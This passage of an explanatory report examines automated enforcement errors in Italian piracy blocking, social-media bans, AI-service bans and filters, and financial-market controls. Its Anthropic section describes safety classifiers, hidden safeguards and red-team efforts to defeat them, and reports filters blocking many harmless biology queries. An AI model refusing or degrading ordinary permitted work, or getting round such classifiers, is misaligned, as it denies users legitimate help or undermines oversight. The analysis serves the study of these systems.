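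France long had more checks on blocking. Its regulator verified each report before providers acted, and every block expired after a set time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limits probably explain why there were few complaints of collateral damage. France has since passed a bill to allow immediate blocking. In Spain, the league had a court order before it began, yet providers also blocked numerous innocent websites that shared Cloudflare addresses with pirate sites. The judge's approval of the blocking system did not guarantee that only pirates used each address reported later.

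### Cloudflare against AGCOM

The 2024 amendment extended the blocking duty to companies anywhere in the world that provide virtual private networks or look up domain names for users. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest lookup services, refused to apply the blocks, and in January 2026 AGCOM fined it about €14 million. Everyeye.it's *Non è vero che non sbaglia* reports that Elisa Giomi, an AGCOM commissioner, cast the only vote against the fine and rejected the idea that the platform makes no mistakes. She had earlier called for the platform's suspension.

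On 17 July 2026 the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, rejected Cloudflare's challenges to Piracy Shield and upheld the fine. Cloudflare said it would appeal. In a statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, it objected that private parties can block large amounts of lawful content without government oversight, meaningful checks or a right of appeal. It also argues that the system conflicts with EU law, including the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms.

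The written rules have provided an unblocking procedure since 2024, so the complaint about a right of appeal overstates the problem with them. The complaint is more accurate for owners who do not know that they need the procedure. By October 2026, more than 121,000 domain names and 20,000 IP addresses had been blocked since the law took effect, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

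### People who never hear about the block

When Content ID flags an upload, the uploader gets a message and a button for disputing the claim, but the owner of a website blocked in Italy because it shares an IP address with a pirate site gets neither. The copyright owner's report identifies the address, which the website's owner may not recognize because a hosting company manages it. The site still works normally outside Italy, so a shop in Denmark might notice a few weeks of poor Italian sales and attribute them to its prices.

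AGCOM has reportedly rejected several requests from Italian citizens for the full list of blocks. Publishing the list could help pirates and their viewers get around the blocks, but pirates would gain less from it than bystanders would, because pirates learn that an address is blocked as soon as their Italian audience disappears. The lookup page that AGCOM opened in 2025 helps only people who already suspect a block and know what to look up. An automatic message to the company that runs each blocked address would reach more of those affected, without publishing anything.

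The other remedies are of little use to an owner who has not been notified of a block. The owner cannot use the five-day procedure without knowing about the block, or claim compensation from a copyright owner whose report they have never seen. Visitors have even less recourse. Someone in Milan who could not open a document on Google Drive that Saturday was neither accused of infringement nor the owner of the blocked address.

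The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this kind of harm in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered a block on one website, hosted on Google Sites, that was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecommunications authority said it could carry out the order only by blocking all of Google Sites. This cut Yıldırım off from his own site, where he published his academic work, although he had no connection with the accused site. He asked the Turkish courts to limit the block to that site, and they refused. In December 2012, three and a half years after the block began, the European Court ruled that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression.

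## Automatic suspension of accounts on social platforms and AI services

People who lose a social media account find out at their next login, whereas the owner of a website blocked by Italian internet providers may never notice. But the account holder may not learn which post caused the ban. A ban also takes away more than a filter that blocks one video, because it can cut someone off from friends, customers and years of photographs at once.

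### From a score to a ban

Suspension often starts with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely it is that a post or account breaks a particular rule. Suppose a classifier for child sexual exploitation gives a beach photograph a score of 0.96. If the platform has set its threshold at 0.95, the software acts on the photograph. With a threshold of 0.98, it leaves the photograph up or passes it to a person. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people.

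Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can permanently ban an account for repeated violations or a single grave one, according to *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation. For most violations, Meta removes the post and often adds a strike to the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning, later ones take away features such as live video, and each expires after a year. Meta disables an account that reaches a set number of strikes, with a separate limit for severe ones. Violations grave enough for a ban on the first offense include posting child abuse material or a credible threat to kill someone.

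Meta can also suspend Facebook accounts temporarily, but it does not do this on Instagram. An Instagram user can therefore go directly from losing access to live video to losing the whole account. The Oversight Board suggested a long but temporary suspension for grave violations with mitigating circumstances.

The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* explains that when a user appeals a ban, Meta promises to look at the account again, and then either reinstates it or makes the ban permanent. The appeal does not suspend the ban, so the account stays offline in the meantime.

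### Why a rare offence leads to many wrongful bans

Suppose 100 of a platform's one million accounts share child abuse material. A classifier flags 95 of them, along with one in every 1,000 innocent accounts. It classifies 99.9 per cent of all accounts correctly, but it flags about 1,000 innocent ones. If the platform bans every flagged account, it bans about 1,095, and about 91 per cent of those bans are wrong.

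In general, let r be the share of accounts that break the rule, s the share of offenders the classifier flags, and f the share of innocent accounts it flags. Then:

share of bans that are wrong = (1 − r)f ÷ [(1 − r)f + rs]

When an offence is rare, wrongful bans outnumber correct ones if f, the share of innocent accounts banned, is greater than roughly r × s, the share of accounts that offend multiplied by the share of offenders caught. In the example, f is about ten times r × s. The same classifier would do well against a common offence. If one account in ten sent spam, it would ban 95,000 spammers and 900 innocent users, so fewer than 1 per cent of its bans would be wrong.

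Raising the threshold reduces the errors but misses more offenders. The higher threshold below flags one innocent user in 100,000:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders banned | 95 | 70 |
| Offenders missed | 5 | 30 |
| Innocent users banned | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of bans that are wrong | 91% | 12.5% |

The platform could also keep the lower threshold and have a person check flagged accounts before banning anyone. That would take 1,095 checks instead of a million. If each check costs 3 and catches 75 per cent of errors, as in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile once the harm to the victim of a wrongful ban exceeds about 4.40. The platform could hide flagged accounts from other users until they are checked, so that the delay does not help offenders.

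These figures are based on one test per account, but a platform may score every post. If the software wrongly flags one harmless picture in 100,000, someone who has posted 500 pictures has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being falsely accused. Requiring several strikes protects people against isolated mistakes, but it is less help to someone who often posts pictures of young-looking friends at the beach, because the classifier may make the same mistake each time.

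### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets a platform ban a user first and provides several kinds of review afterwards. Under Article 17, the platform must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons no later than when the restriction begins. The statement must include the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

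Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). This rule applies only to complaints, so a platform may still ban someone automatically. The Act sets no minimum time for the human review, and a reviewer who sees the classifier's decision first may be inclined to agree with it.

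Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21, usually at little or no cost. The platform must engage in good faith, but the ruling does not bind it. A user who wants a binding ruling has to go to court.

Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million entries from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. In principle, outsiders could use these entries to review whole moderation systems. But *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that the database has no field to show that an action was taken against an account rather than a post. Platforms therefore file bans under "other", a category that contains more than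 three-quarters of Meta's entries.

The entries are also unreliable about automation. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none. According to its entries, it handled practically every case by hand on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, while their own transparency reports described extensive automation. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, the European Commission says platforms make half of all moderation decisions without human control. If that figure relies on these labels, the true share is probably higher.

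Some decisions seem to be missing from the database. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its rules, but the database contained only about 170,000 of them.

### Reversal rates and error rates

In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, reported approving 42 per cent of EU users' appeals in the second half of 2025.

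A high reversal rate can be a sign of careful review. Two hypothetical platforms each ban 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. On each platform, 200 of the wrongly banned people and 300 offenders appeal. One platform examines the appeals properly and restores the 200 innocent users, so its reversal rate is 40 per cent. The other skims the appeals and restores only 50 of those users, for a rate of 10 per cent. Both platforms made the same number of mistakes, but the second looks four times as accurate because it corrected fewer of them.

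*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three researchers at Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), argues that successful appeals still give a minimum error rate. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7 per cent were wrong, however unusual the people who appealed. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3 per cent would have broken its promise, unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were made for reasons other than a mistake in the original decision, such as goodwill or new evidence.

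The method can show that a platform has missed its target but cannot show that the platform has met it, since a platform can hide errors by granting fewer appeals. The method is also hard to apply under European law. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish an accuracy figure without defining accuracy or requiring a target in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that were not overturned, and then improve its score by rejecting complaints.

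For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported that its automated moderation had a rounded accuracy of 100 per cent but a precision of 96 per cent. Precision is the share of automatic removals that were correct, so by Facebook's measure 4 per cent were wrong. Accuracy is higher because it also counts all the harmless cases, and Meta removes less than 1 per cent of content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The error rate per scan in Dutch parking counts harmless cases in the same way.

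A system can have an overall precision of 96 per cent even if its classifier for one rare offence is very bad. Suppose 10,000 of a million removals are for that offence, and nine in ten of these are wrong, while 3 per cent of the other removals are wrong. The overall precision is still 96 per cent. An auditor would have to sample removals for the rare offence separately to find the problem.

### How few bans get an independent review

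Banned users have had particular trouble getting an outside body to look at their case. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under Article 21, began accepting complaints about suspended accounts in June 2025. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000, of which over 5,000 fell within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But it could examine the content behind the ban in fewer than 150 cases, because platforms usually could not or would not supply it. It overturned 35 per cent of those bans, or about 50.

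If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default, but the platform is free to ignore the ruling. Across all types of dispute, 72 per cent of the centre's decisions in the year to March 2026 were defaults. Platforms lost 88 per cent of all decisions, and 59 per cent when defaults are excluded.

The centre works better when a platform cooperates. A Romanian user complained in March 2025 that TikTok had suspended their account for hate speech. The centre received the post in May and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike, and TikTok did both. The centre takes an average of 65 days to decide a dispute.

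The centre asks only for the last post before the suspension. If the platform banned someone for a series of strikes, that post may not be enough to judge whether the ban was fair. It also does not handle cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. This leaves out people accused in the rare-offence example, whose reputations are most at risk.

### Meta's wave of bans in 2025

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, in many cases for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition. Meta admitted in June that there was a problem with bans of Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

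According to the BBC, Instagram did not tell three people who lost access to their accounts which post was to blame. The owner of a dress shop in Eindhoven lost an account with more than 5,000 followers that she had spent five years building, and lost customers as a result. A man in Cheshire with advanced lung cancer was cut off for 12 days from the private groups where patients exchange advice about treatment. A 21-year-old in Texas who hoped to work as a lawyer for children wondered whether a picture of her and a friend in bikini tops had triggered the software. In the Dutch shop owner's case, Instagram's failure to identify the post is hard to reconcile with Article 17.

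Some accounts came back only after a journalist asked about them. The Texan had already appealed, but Instagram restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. It also restored the dress shop's account, then suspended the owner's personal account five minutes later.

Instagram banned a former teacher in London. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him for the first time. Facebook let him back two days later, but Instagram did not. Meta had apparently reversed the first ban without fixing what caused it.

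Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the bans were wrong. The petition doesn't provide a reliable estimate, since some signatories may have broken the rules. In July, Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If only 1 per cent of those removals were mistakes, Meta wrongly removed 6,350 accounts.

The complaints continued into 2026. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a banned account, many from people who said they had been unable to appeal or had never received an explanation. The Board cannot hear such users' appeals, and took this case only because Meta referred it. According to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026), Meta reduced its moderation staff for the EU from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, in line with its plan to shift the work to AI.

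The case shows the harm that slow enforcement can do. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. It identified the threats and banned the account only after the journalist had complained twice to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the ban but found that the delay had exposed her to intolerable risk. She needed contacts inside Meta to get the account removed, much as the wrongly banned users needed the BBC to get theirs back.

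### Bans at Anthropic

AI companies also ban users automatically. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses specially prompted or trained versions of its Claude models as classifiers to look for violations during conversations. It also compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. It can ban accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve.

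The latest figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The others are from earlier editions of that page, published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
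| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about 8-fold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic's classifiers may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its staff may have become more willing to admit them. The totals are not enough to tell, partly because they are not broken down by the reason for the ban. Someone who opened hundreds of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal, so a large number of such bans would keep the appeal rate low even if many ordinary users had been banned by mistake.

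The 42,000 reversals equal 0.4 per cent of the bans in the same six months. This is only an approximate minimum for the error rate, because some reversals probably concern bans from 2025, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method fails unless the reversals and the decisions belong to the same group.

Users banned by Anthropic can fill out an appeal form, which requires them to log in with the banned account. According to Anthropic's support site, they can also export their data, even after a ban for violating the usage policy. The export preserves their old conversations but does not help them finish work that depends on the model. By contrast, many of the Oversight Board's commenters could not download their content after Meta banned them.

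### Filters that pass a request to a weaker model

A ban is a severe response to one suspicious question. AI companies can instead refuse the request or have a less capable model answer it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes the second approach. When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or flagged an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that it would tell users each time.

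The safety case for acting immediately is that an answer can't be taken back. If Fable 5 gave someone the missing step in making a biological weapon, banning them the next day would be too late. Having a person read every request first would make the service unusably slow. Anthropic also argues that without such a broad filter, it would have had to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

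Most of the people this filter stops will be harmless. Suppose there are a million sessions, ten of them by dangerous attackers, and the filter catches all ten while intervening in 5 per cent of sessions. It then stops 49,990 harmless users. If each loses time or quality worth 0.50, the total loss is about 25,000, and the filter is worthwhile if each attacker would have caused more than 2,500 in damage. A biological attack would cause vastly more. The same error rate would be indefensible if the filter banned the people it stopped.

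Some users encounter the filter far more often than the average, however. A biologist could meet it all day, while someone planning a holiday might never see it. Silicon Canals reported that in the first days the filter sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, including many that were almost certainly harmless. The company narrowed the filter in August, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85 per cent in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

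Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that users could not see, according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. These applied to some requests about building advanced AI, such as the infrastructure for training it. The system made Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt, instead of switching models. Anthropic said this would affect a small percentage of users. Users who know that a filter has stopped them can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. A researcher affected by the hidden safeguards might blame the poor answer on the model or on their own question, and would have no decision to appeal.

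Outside review of these filters has focused on dangerous requests that get through. Before the launch, Anthropic offered rewards for finding a general method of defeating the classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The figures for how often the filters intervene come from Anthropic itself. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations encountered over-blocking when they tried to measure Fable 5's abilities, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

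People whom Anthropic bans or blocks have weaker rights to outside review than Facebook users do. Only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Digital Services Act, and Appeals Centre Europe does not cover the service. A European who depended on the account for a living might be able to challenge a fully automated ban under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Anthropic has introduced a form of prior review for biologists that examines the person instead of each request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with more permissive biology filters. This spares verified researchers many interruptions, but a student or amateur with an equally harmless question may not qualify.

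## Automatic halts, order blocks and liquidations in financial markets

AI companies filter dangerous requests immediately because nobody can take back an answer. A stock exchange can often void a trade and return the shares and money. American stock markets still rely mainly on automatic controls that act before a bad trade happens, because computers send orders far faster than people could check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, approves the exchanges' rules in advance, including the percentages that trigger the controls.

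A halt temporarily stops everyone from trading, including people who have broken no rule, so it is a looser example of automated enforcement than a fine. An order block stops one trader's order. A forced liquidation, which is common on crypto exchanges, closes a trader's position without the trader's approval.

### Halts and price bands

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. The SEC's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the thresholds:

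| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, trading stops today at 5,580, again at 5,220, and for the rest of the day at 4,800.

Individual shares have a separate control called Limit Up-Limit Down. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. The width is usually 5, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the share's price and category, with wider limits for the cheapest shares. With a 5 per cent band and an average of $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

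The software cannot distinguish a price fall caused by bad news from one caused by a typing error, but it does not need to, because if the news is real, sellers only wait five minutes before trading at the lower price. The pause also ends automatically, whereas a website wrongly blocked in Italy stays blocked until someone acts.

### The cancelled trades of 6 May 2010

Price bands were a response to a crash that lasted about 20 minutes. At 2:42 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 3.9 per cent on the day. Five minutes later it was down 9.16 per cent, and it then regained most of that five-minute drop in about a minute and a half. The market-wide halts in force at the time did not trigger because they required a larger fall.

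Some individual shares fell much further. *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), testimony to the Senate by the head of the SEC, described a share that opened and closed above $40 but traded at one cent in between. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell at the best available price once a share drops to a chosen level. Professional traders had withdrawn their serious offers to buy, leaving only "stub quotes", placeholder bids of as little as a cent that nobody expected to use. The automatic sell orders went through at those prices, though Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped them.

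After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The cancellations affected 326 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like ordinary stocks. The trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts the number of cancelled trades at more than 20,000. That was roughly one in 850 of the more than 17 million trades made between 2 and 3 p.m.

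The 60 per cent cut-off was hard to defend to investors whose losses fell just short of it. For a share that had been trading at $40, the cut-off was $16. An investor whose stop-loss order sold at $16 got the share back, but one who sold at $16.50 lost $23.50 a share and got nothing. FOW notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

The exchanges had also chosen the cancellation threshold after seeing the trades. Their rules already allowed them to cancel trades 10 per cent away from the normal price when an event involved five or more securities, but let officials choose a higher figure. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010), the process was not clear or transparent to people in the market and added to their confusion that day. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the announcement of which trades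 would stand was delayed because officials took time to settle on a percentage.

One reason to cancel few trades was that every seller who gets a share back takes it from a buyer. Suppose a trader bought a share at $15 during the crash and sold it at $35 a few minutes later, for a profit of $20. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they do not own and must buy one at $40 to deliver it, which turns the profit into a $5 loss. Schapiro acknowledged that cancellations could hurt people who had taken a real risk by buying when everyone else was selling.

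The prospect of cancellation may even have deepened the crash. When some firms' automated systems shut down that afternoon, their traders had to decide whether to resume. According to the regulators' report, which FOW quotes, the traders considered, among other things, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades. A remedy after the fact can therefore discourage people from buying when buyers are most needed.

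In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades in large events. Exchanges would cancel trades at least 10 per cent away from the reference price if an event involved five to 19 securities, and at least 30 per cent away if it involved 20 or more. Under the 30 per cent rule, anyone who sold at $28 or less would have got the share back, including the investor who sold at $16.50. Officials could still choose a different reference price in some cases, and two firms that commented on the rule objected that this left much of the old uncertainty. The investment firm Wellington wanted regulators to concentrate on preventing bad trades and to allow cancellation only in extraordinary circumstances.

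The SEC approved five-minute pauses for single stocks in June 2010 and the Limit Up-Limit Down bands in May 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*.

### What an exchange will cancel now

Since October 2022, a trade made within the price bands during regular hours generally stands. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises American brokers, argued for this change in a filing that the SEC published as *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022). FINRA reasoned that the bands could protect better than cancellation because they prevent erroneous trades, and that traders need to know their trades will stand.

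Cancellation remains available mainly for trades before and after regular hours, for securities that the bands do not cover, and for failures of the bands themselves. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* sets out how far a price normally has to be from the last sale:

| Price of the last sale | Regular hours, securities without bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
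| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

Suppose a share last traded at $40 and someone sells it at 8 a.m. for $35. Nasdaq can void the sale because the price is 12.5 per cent below the last trade. A sale at $37 would stand because it is only 7.5 per cent below. The 10 and 30 per cent thresholds for events involving many securities also remain in force.

A broker must normally file a complaint within 30 minutes of the trade, giving the trade's time, price and size and why the broker thinks it was an error. Nasdaq usually decides within another 30 minutes, and no later than the start of regular trading the next day. Officials can also review trades without a complaint.

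NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* give the side that loses a ruling on a trade 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a deputy, and representatives of two member firms unconnected with the trade. If the panel upholds the ruling, the firm that appealed pays $500. Nobody can appeal a ruling that several exchanges made jointly, because so many trades are involved that the market needs an immediate final answer. Firms can still take a dispute to arbitration.

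The bands fail if they start from the wrong price. In one of FINRA's examples, a company merges every ten of its shares into one, so the share price should rise from $5 to $50. Trading opens at $5 by mistake, and the software sets a band from $4.50 to $5.50. Trades at about a tenth of the proper price then fall inside the band. The calculation is correct but the starting price is wrong, much as the English motorway cameras measured speed accurately but applied the wrong limit. FINRA's rule lets an official substitute the $50 price and cancel the trades.

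### The market access rule

Price bands do not stop a firm from buying far more shares than it intended at ordinary prices. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) addressed that risk by requiring brokers that connect directly to an exchange to control the orders they send. Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the broker's identifier without effective checks.

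Under the rule, a broker's systems must block an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. If a customer with a $1 million limit already holds $900,000 of shares and tries to buy another $200,000, the software rejects the order. The systems must also block apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong.

No person approves each order, so these controls are automated enforcement before the trade. A broker must review the controls at least once a year to check that they work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Unlike the Home Office with models of speed camera, the SEC does not test each broker's software before the broker uses it.

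### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Most of what follows comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's technicians had to install new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

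Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened in 2012, the eighth server received the signal and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

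From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Knight had limits, but they could not stop an order. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a limit of $2 million, which Knight had not connected to its trading system. At the average rate that morning, the firm's unwanted positions grew by $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits and gave no alerts. While looking for the cause, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

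Under the price rules adopted after the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent. In most of the other stocks, the firms and investors on the other side of Knight's trades kept their gains. This was harsh on Knight, but it put the loss on the firm that had made the mistake. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival the following year.

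The market access rule had been in force for more than a year. The SEC found that Knight had broken it by failing to compare the orders leaving its servers with those coming in, and by having no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. When Knight first assessed its controls under the rule, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned, either then or in later reviews. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its systems.

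The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so the fear of losing its own money had been a much larger incentive to prevent errors, and even that had not been enough. This fits Shavell's point about firms that underestimate a risk. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

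### Liquidations on crypto exchanges

Many crypto traders borrow to make larger bets. Suppose a trader puts up $10,000 as collateral for a position of one bitcoin, priced at $100,000. If the price falls to $90,000, the collateral is gone. To avoid being left with an unpaid debt, the exchange automatically closes the position a little earlier, say at $91,000, when $1,000 is left. This is called a forced liquidation, and the trader agreed to it in advance. If the exchange waited for human review, the price could fall below $90,000 and leave the trader in debt.

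In a crash, the exchange may not find a buyer at $91,000. Ignoring fees, the result depends on the price it gets:

| Result of the liquidation | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The exchange sells at $90,500 | The trader loses $9,500 |
| It sells at $88,000 and has an insurance fund | The trader loses $10,000 and the fund loses $2,000 |
| The market price is $88,000 and the fund is empty | The trader loses $10,000 and a winning trader gives up $2,000 |

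The last row describes auto-deleveraging. The exchange picks a trader who bet on a fall, usually one with a large profit and a lot of borrowing, and closes that trader's position against the losing one at $90,000. If that trader entered at $100,000, they receive $10,000 instead of the $12,000 their bet is worth at the market price.

The harm can be much greater if the winning bet was a hedge. A trader who owns a bitcoin and bets the same amount on a fall is protected whichever way the price moves. If the exchange closes the bet at $90,000 and bitcoin then drops to $80,000, the trader loses $10,000 that the hedge would have covered. The exchange's terms allow it to close the position even though the trader broke no rule and had enough collateral, because someone has to absorb the loss.

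### The crash of 10 and 11 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. Within 24 hours, exchanges had liquidated more than $19 billion of positions belonging to over 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. CoinGlass said the true total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one liquidation per second. The traders' own losses were smaller, because the $19 billion is the full size of their positions. With ten times leverage, for example, a trader puts up only $10,000 for a $100,000 position.

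Each forced sale in a liquidation pushes the price down and can trigger further liquidations. A comparable fall in the S&P 500 during the main part of the trading day would have halted American stock markets twice. Crypto exchanges trade around the clock in many countries and had no common halt.

The fiercest dispute was over the prices Binance used to value collateral. Some customers had put up USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on other large markets. A customer with 100,000 USDe who needed $80,000 of collateral was safe at the price elsewhere, but had only $65,000 at Binance's price and faced liquidation. Two other tokens, representing holdings of ether and solana, also fell far below the value of the coins behind them.

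Guy Young, the founder of Ethena, which issues USDe, said the problem was confined to one exchange, whose software relied on its own thinly traded market instead of deeper markets elsewhere. Binance replied that the wider crash had reached its lowest point before the three tokens lost their value, so their prices could not have caused it. Both can be right, because Binance may have liquidated some customers at a price that made no sense even if the tokens had no part in starting the crash.

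Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had used the three tokens as collateral, and changed how it calculated their prices. It later announced a $400 million programme, with $300 million in vouchers for liquidated traders and $100 million in loans for institutions, but denied liability for their losses. At dYdX, a smaller exchange whose system had stopped for about eight hours, token holders were asked to vote on payments of up to $462,000. Hyperliquid, which used auto-deleveraging heavily that night, emphasised that it had stayed online and taken on no bad debt.

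These payments helped people quickly, but each exchange decided whether its own prices had been wrong and whom to pay. An American broker that disputes a cancelled share trade can point to thresholds written before the event and, in most cases, take the dispute to a panel that includes outsiders, while a Binance customer whose collateral was bitcoin had no equivalent rule.

### Why trades are easier to correct, and for whom

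Trades are unusually easy to reverse. The loss is mostly money, computers record the time and price of every order, and the exchange knows which firms were on each side and can notify both within minutes. By contrast, people wrongly accused by MiDAS sometimes learned of a fraud finding only after losing a tax refund. Stock exchanges also decide most complaints before the next day's trading, when few people have made other plans that depend on the trade.

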